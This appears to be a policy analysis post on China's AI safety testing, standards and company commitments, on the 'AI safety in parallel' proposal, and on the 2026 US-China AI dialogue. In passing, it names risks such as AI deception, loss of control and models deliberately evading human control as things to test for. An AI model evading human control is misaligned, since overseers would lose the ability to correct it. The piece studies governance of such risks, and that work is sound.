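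CAICT has tested models since 2024. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, adding deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. The published results have been much narrower, covering only hallucinations and the security of coding models in 2025. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists tests of smartphone AI and of how independently AI can write code. CAICT also publishes results without naming the models, so users can't tell which companies did badly.

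Concordia AI runs its own public risk monitor. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### The companies' promises

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies (sixteen by Singer and Sheehan's count), including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. The text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, whose signatories promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that China can adopt foreign ideas without a treaty when they fit its interests.

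The follow-through has been poor. The companies renewed their promises under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek and some others did not take part. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed them around the time of the Paris summit. AI Frontiers reported that none of the three had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. In February 2026 thirteen Chinese companies signed new commitments on AI agents.

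### From framework to standards

Standards may matter more than promises because Chinese regulators can make standards binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 for signs of what might come next. Specialists from government-linked institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework.

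The framework covers nearly thirty risks. It contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including the concern that criminals could use them to train malicious models. The proposed remedy is only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The drafters also feared that "extremist groups and terrorists" could obtain knowledge of CBRN weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data. They suggested addressing loss of control with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, with humans keeping the final decision.

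Regulators are also meant to grade risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five grades from "low" to "extremely serious".

Sheehan and Singer think the drafters wrote mainly for Chinese officials and developers. The CAC released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a list of the standards needed to implement that version within four months, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content took effect in 2025. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

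Zhou Bowen now leads much of this work as chair of an AI safety working group that TC260 set up on 20 March 2026. Previously, a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing did most of it. Zhou's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. At the first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year were more ordinary, including agents, companion chatbots, safety guardrails and data protection. None explicitly concerns CBRN weapons or loss of control, so a company could meet all these standards and still know little about the frontier risks that worry Zhou.

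### Why the companies test less

In May 2026 Sheehan told ChinaTalk that frontier-risk testing at Chinese companies was "nowhere near the level" of that at American ones. He blamed regulation, describing a "funny inverse" in which Chinese companies have so many obligations to their government that they don't add voluntary tests, while American companies have historically faced few rules and put much of their energy into voluntary testing.

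Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended WAIC in 2026, heard something similar. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and find the existing rules burdensome. Several people told him that American chip controls added to the problem by leaving companies with less computing power for tests. The shortage is real, but Chinese companies have an interest in saying so because they want the controls lifted.

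Regulation is probably only part of the explanation. Sheehan has also said that China sees itself as behind and expects others to run into the dangers first, which would discourage testing even without the content rules. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. Companies took these steps while the content rules remained, which is hard to explain if the regulatory burden was decisive. Stronger models and the shock of Mythos probably played a part.

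Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, expected more testing for that reason. He argued that if Chinese companies were nine months behind, one of them would have a model like Mythos in nine months, and the government would then want to know more than whether it criticised the Party. Julian Gewirtz compared AI with China's internet giants, which had considerable freedom as long as they censored content, until officials saw wider risks and cracked down.

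Sheehan describes the same history as three stages, "control, harness, govern", in which Beijing first controls a technology's political effects, then uses it for growth, and finally deals with its effects on society. He thought AI had just reached the third stage, with new rules on human-like chatbots in April 2026. Those rules cover addiction and harm to children, so even at this stage Beijing has not yet required tests for frontier risks.

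### Does China worry less about terrorists?

The dangers Beijing tests for will depend partly on whom it fears. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan tentatively suggested that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the United States does, and both other participants objected. Sheehan said Chinese officials do worry about terrorism, but they picture domestic terrorists from one particular ethnic group.

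Schneider called this "a bad take". He thought the Party could easily imagine a biological attack by Falun Gong, the spiritual movement it has banned. He also cited Xinjiang, where by some accounts fear of foreign ideology and of terrorists from abroad first prompted the harsh turn in policy. Because of censorship, he argued, people in China can barely discuss terrorism in public, so outsiders may wrongly assume they are calm about it.

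Gewirtz suggested a comparison with Japan, which has suffered a sarin gas attack. Nobody in the conversation knew whether Japan is more anxious than similar countries about AI and chemical weapons, but if it isn't, beliefs about what AI can do probably matter more than experience of terrorism.

Sheehan maintained that the Party mainly fears the United States, and said this was true of CBRN weapons too. He acknowledged that someone who studies Southeast Asia's scam compounds might see it differently.

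Framework 2.0 and CnAISDA's founding text both mention terrorists, which gives Schneider and Gewirtz some support, but practice is closer to Sheehan's view. Graylin found in July 2026 that regulators and companies still gave such misuse little attention, although he thought Beijing would be more willing to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than against loss of control. That September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. A requirement to test models for biological misuse would be much better evidence that official thinking has changed.

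## What Sheehan thinks the United States and China can do together

An accident involving a Chinese AI model could affect other countries, so Americans have their own reasons to want Chinese companies to test for frontier risks. Sheehan builds on that shared interest in a proposal he calls "AI safety in parallel", published in July 2026, two months after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. Under it, each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange limited information to help both do it better.

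### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan assumes that the two countries will keep racing and that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. But a model that could design a pathogen or escape its operators would threaten the country that built it, whatever its rival was doing. Each government can act on that threat without a treaty. He therefore expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, not in negotiations between them.

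The next step would be for each side to tell the other about emerging threats and the best ways it has found to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Sheehan thinks the most valuable subject is how to test models for new abilities, such as discovering pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Governments would handle the sensitive parts. Experts who are not acting as officials could discuss the rest in Track II dialogues, for which CnAISDA is an obvious contact point.

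Technical research on frontier safety started earlier in the United States, so Americans would have more to teach at first. Sheehan doesn't expect that to last, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's regulators, who have spent four years running a system of registration, testing and technical standards without dramatically slowing innovation. He wouldn't copy the system, since much of it conflicts with American ideas about free speech and the state's power over companies.

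Talking also shows each side what the other understands. Leaders who know nothing about their rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none, which gives them a reason to cut corners too. The Americans can't simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes some risk "very seriously", but Sheehan says dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding, not in its good intentions.

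Sheehan admits that understanding a risk does not guarantee action. The gap between understanding and action could be wide in China, because the experts it sends abroad tend to be the ones who take frontier risk most seriously, and they can't order companies to run tests. An American delegation could come home impressed by its counterparts and still know little about what happens inside Alibaba or DeepSeek.

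Sheehan's one firm limit is that the United States should not loosen its export controls on AI chips in return for Chinese promises on safety. He argues that making AI safe is a long and changing problem, and that a government will not get far if it works on it half-heartedly as a concession to someone else. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would walk away. He would consider any binding agreement a bonus.

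### Could it help a rival?

A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. It includes tasks and a way to score the answers, which a developer can use to train a model as well as to check one. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that testing specialists disagree on how to handle this, but he came away thinking that the two countries could share fairly high-level information about how they test.

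Sheehan's rule is to share measures that improve a model's safety much more than its capability. If a measure made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he says, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a Chinese model has a 4 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the United States a trillion dollars. If "25 per cent safer" means that the chance falls by a quarter, to 3 in 1,000, the expected saving to the United States is a billion dollars. Sharing the method also makes a rival's model 2 per cent more capable, so it is worthwhile if that added capability costs the United States less than a billion dollars. If the method instead made the model 2 per cent safer and 25 per cent more capable, the expected saving would fall to 80 million dollars and the rival would gain far more, so Washington would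 do better to keep the method secret.

Nobody can measure either percentage this precisely. It also matters where the extra capability appears, since a small improvement across all tasks is much less worrying than one concentrated in designing viruses. A developer with a safer model may also release it sooner or give it more freedom, which would offset some of the safety gain. Sheehan offers the figures only as an illustration and says the balance would need close monitoring. If exchanging technical details looked too risky, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

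Sheehan used similar reasoning in 2024, when he pointed out that the United States had given the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations during the Cold War, because some safety technology is worth giving even to an enemy. That case was easier than AI because a device that stops a warhead from going off by accident doesn't make the warhead more powerful, so the second number in his later example would be close to zero.

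Sheehan acknowledged that AI had no such device to share, and that even if someone invented one, the two countries would still face "enormous technical, strategic, and political obstacles". His 2026 proposal doesn't depend on an invention, because tests and working practices already exist, but they are harder to separate from the capabilities they measure.

Sharing safety methods also carries a risk of free-riding. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they think the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can use the results. Shared safety methods might then save Chinese companies money that they would spend on capabilities.

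Sheehan replies that Chinese models matter even if the American lead grows, so Americans should want the tests China runs for its own security to be good. This is convincing if the companies would otherwise skip the tests, as most seem to, but less so if they were about to develop good tests anyway.

### How China answered the call for a slowdown

Several leaders of the American AI industry want to go much further than Sheehan and favour "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require pacing. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the Chinese government made no official statement.

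That changed on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) describe it in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, the essay set out the dangers of unrestrained development and a plan for a possible slowdown in developing new models. But Amodei warned that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over "authoritarian regimes", chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, allowed.

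To protect that lead, Amodei called for tighter export controls and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation" of American models, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted action against smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China.

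The official response was harsh. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the talk in America "fearmongering", and the Commerce Ministry said the essay proved that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Editorials in *Global Times* and *China Daily* attacked what they saw as an American plan to hold Chinese companies back, then use its lead to write the world's safety rules without China.

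*Global Times* also interviewed Chinese researchers, and some of their objections were reasonable. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, noted that Amodei asked for measures to slow China down while accepting that pacing would eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The newspaper then published Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts said that both Amodei's side and his American opponents wanted to contain China.

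Sheehan and Zhuang think "skepticism" describes the view of China's wider technology and policy community better than rejection, and that observers who concluded China had rejected any cooperation on safety went too far. They note that the official replies contained little about slowing down and a great deal about how Amodei had described China. They argue that if a proposal comes with an attack on the Party, the Party will always answer the attack.

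Much of the coverage in China's technology and business press was fairly factual, reporting what American executives had said and explaining the different camps. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives or asked whether a slowdown was feasible. A different messenger or a workable way to check compliance might ease such doubts, but would not overcome a refusal on principle. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community also spoke of growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one possible response.

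Those conversations are the strongest evidence for Sheehan and Zhuang's view, but outsiders can't check them or tell how many people share the interest. Sheehan and Zhuang do not claim that the community is embracing pacing.

Two weeks after their article appeared, Gao Wen, a scientist who has briefed the Politburo, went beyond scepticism and objected to slowing down itself. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He said China should not restrict AI in ways that hinder its development "simply because of one concern or another". This is unsurprising from Gao, who has long regarded human-level AI as distant. He also said that regulation should aim to make AI systems trustworthy, which leaves more room for Sheehan's modest exchanges than for Amodei's slowdown.

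### Is parallel action too weak?

People who want a treaty or a joint slowdown think that separate national efforts won't be enough. While the race continues, a country that spends extra time on safety risks falling behind, so both may do less safety work than they would like. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if they both held back.

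Sheehan told Thompson that this dynamic is real. But he doubts a further claim, common among American national security officials, that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. His doubt supports his proposal, because a government that does not expect to lose everything by coming second can more easily spend time on safety.

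Sheehan's main answer to the treaty advocates is that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He thinks starting with modest goals could lay a more solid foundation than aiming for a non-proliferation treaty and failing. But he concedes that, depending on where the technology goes, his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case "we will need to adapt quickly".

Sheehan doesn't say what event would show that the approach had failed, or how governments that had only exchanged information could move to binding limits in time. If AI advances as fast as the supporters of pacing fear, this gap is the weakest part of his case.

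In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) takes almost the opposite view on bargaining. He argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

The two may disagree less than it seems, because they want different things from China. Sheehan wants good safety research, which a reluctant government can easily do badly. A slowdown depends less on the government's enthusiasm, because it requires companies to stop training larger models, and inspectors might be able to check that. His argument against trading chips for safety promises is therefore weaker against trading chips for a verifiable limit on training. But such a deal would need reciprocal restraint, which he thinks neither country will accept at present.

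### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

The two governments have moved towards talks on AI faster than their history suggested. Julian Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that senior American officials openly mocked AI safety early in Trump's second term. He thought Anthropic's Mythos model had changed their minds. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI.

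The prospects looked poor again in September. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, according to ChinaTechNews's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). But on 24 September, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI that month, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

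Xi was then in Washington on a state visit. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries had agreed by the end of the visit to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

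The United States and China have now agreed on an incident channel, which goes further than Sheehan had expected. In May he doubted that they would set up a hotline and call each other as soon as something went wrong. In mid-November, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

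Some people on the Chinese side had apparently thought about these gaps. After the September talks, a person involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and the specifics would have to wait for November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?") suggested that the two countries first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report one.

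Bessent's plans were close to Sheehan's proposal. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the leaders' meeting to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. Xi urged the two countries there to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

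The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The two statements are compatible, since a country can reject worldwide rules and still make an arrangement with one rival. But Trump did not explain in that remark what the guardrails would be, and jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

The clearest point came from Bessent, who says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement addresses a different danger from the ones Sheehan wants the two countries to test for.

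It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, and a government has clearly confirmed only the September session. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the November round as due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's (2026) article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"). Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

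That session was part of the trade talks, which fits badly with Sheehan's rule against bargaining. Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, though this doesn't prove that anyone offered safety promises for chips. The chip dispute also continues, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship after Shenzhen. Sheehan wants to keep safety separate from the chip controls, but many of Amodei's Chinese critics see those controls as the reason to distrust American talk of safety.

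### Talk in place of action

Because so little has been settled, some critics think the diplomacy has become a substitute for action. One is Jeffrey Prescott, who wrote on Carnegie's Emissary blog, where Sheehan had published his own proposal. Prescott complained that Trump "threw Xi a party" and warned that people may remember the summit as a fatal blunder in which both governments and the AI industry chose "ceremony over action".

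Sheehan never expected much from the summits themselves. In May he wanted the two countries to focus on working-level technical conversations about testing, and Gewirtz doubted that two leaders could discuss the subject in such detail. Sheehan thinks a dialogue is worth having, even if the leaders sign nothing, as long as it improves each country's domestic tests or gives each a more accurate picture of the other's safeguards.

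That is a fair defence of talking, but failure would be hard to recognise because Sheehan's proposal sets no deadline and no minimum that either country must do at home. A government that wanted to avoid regulating its own companies could keep attending the meetings and cite them as progress.
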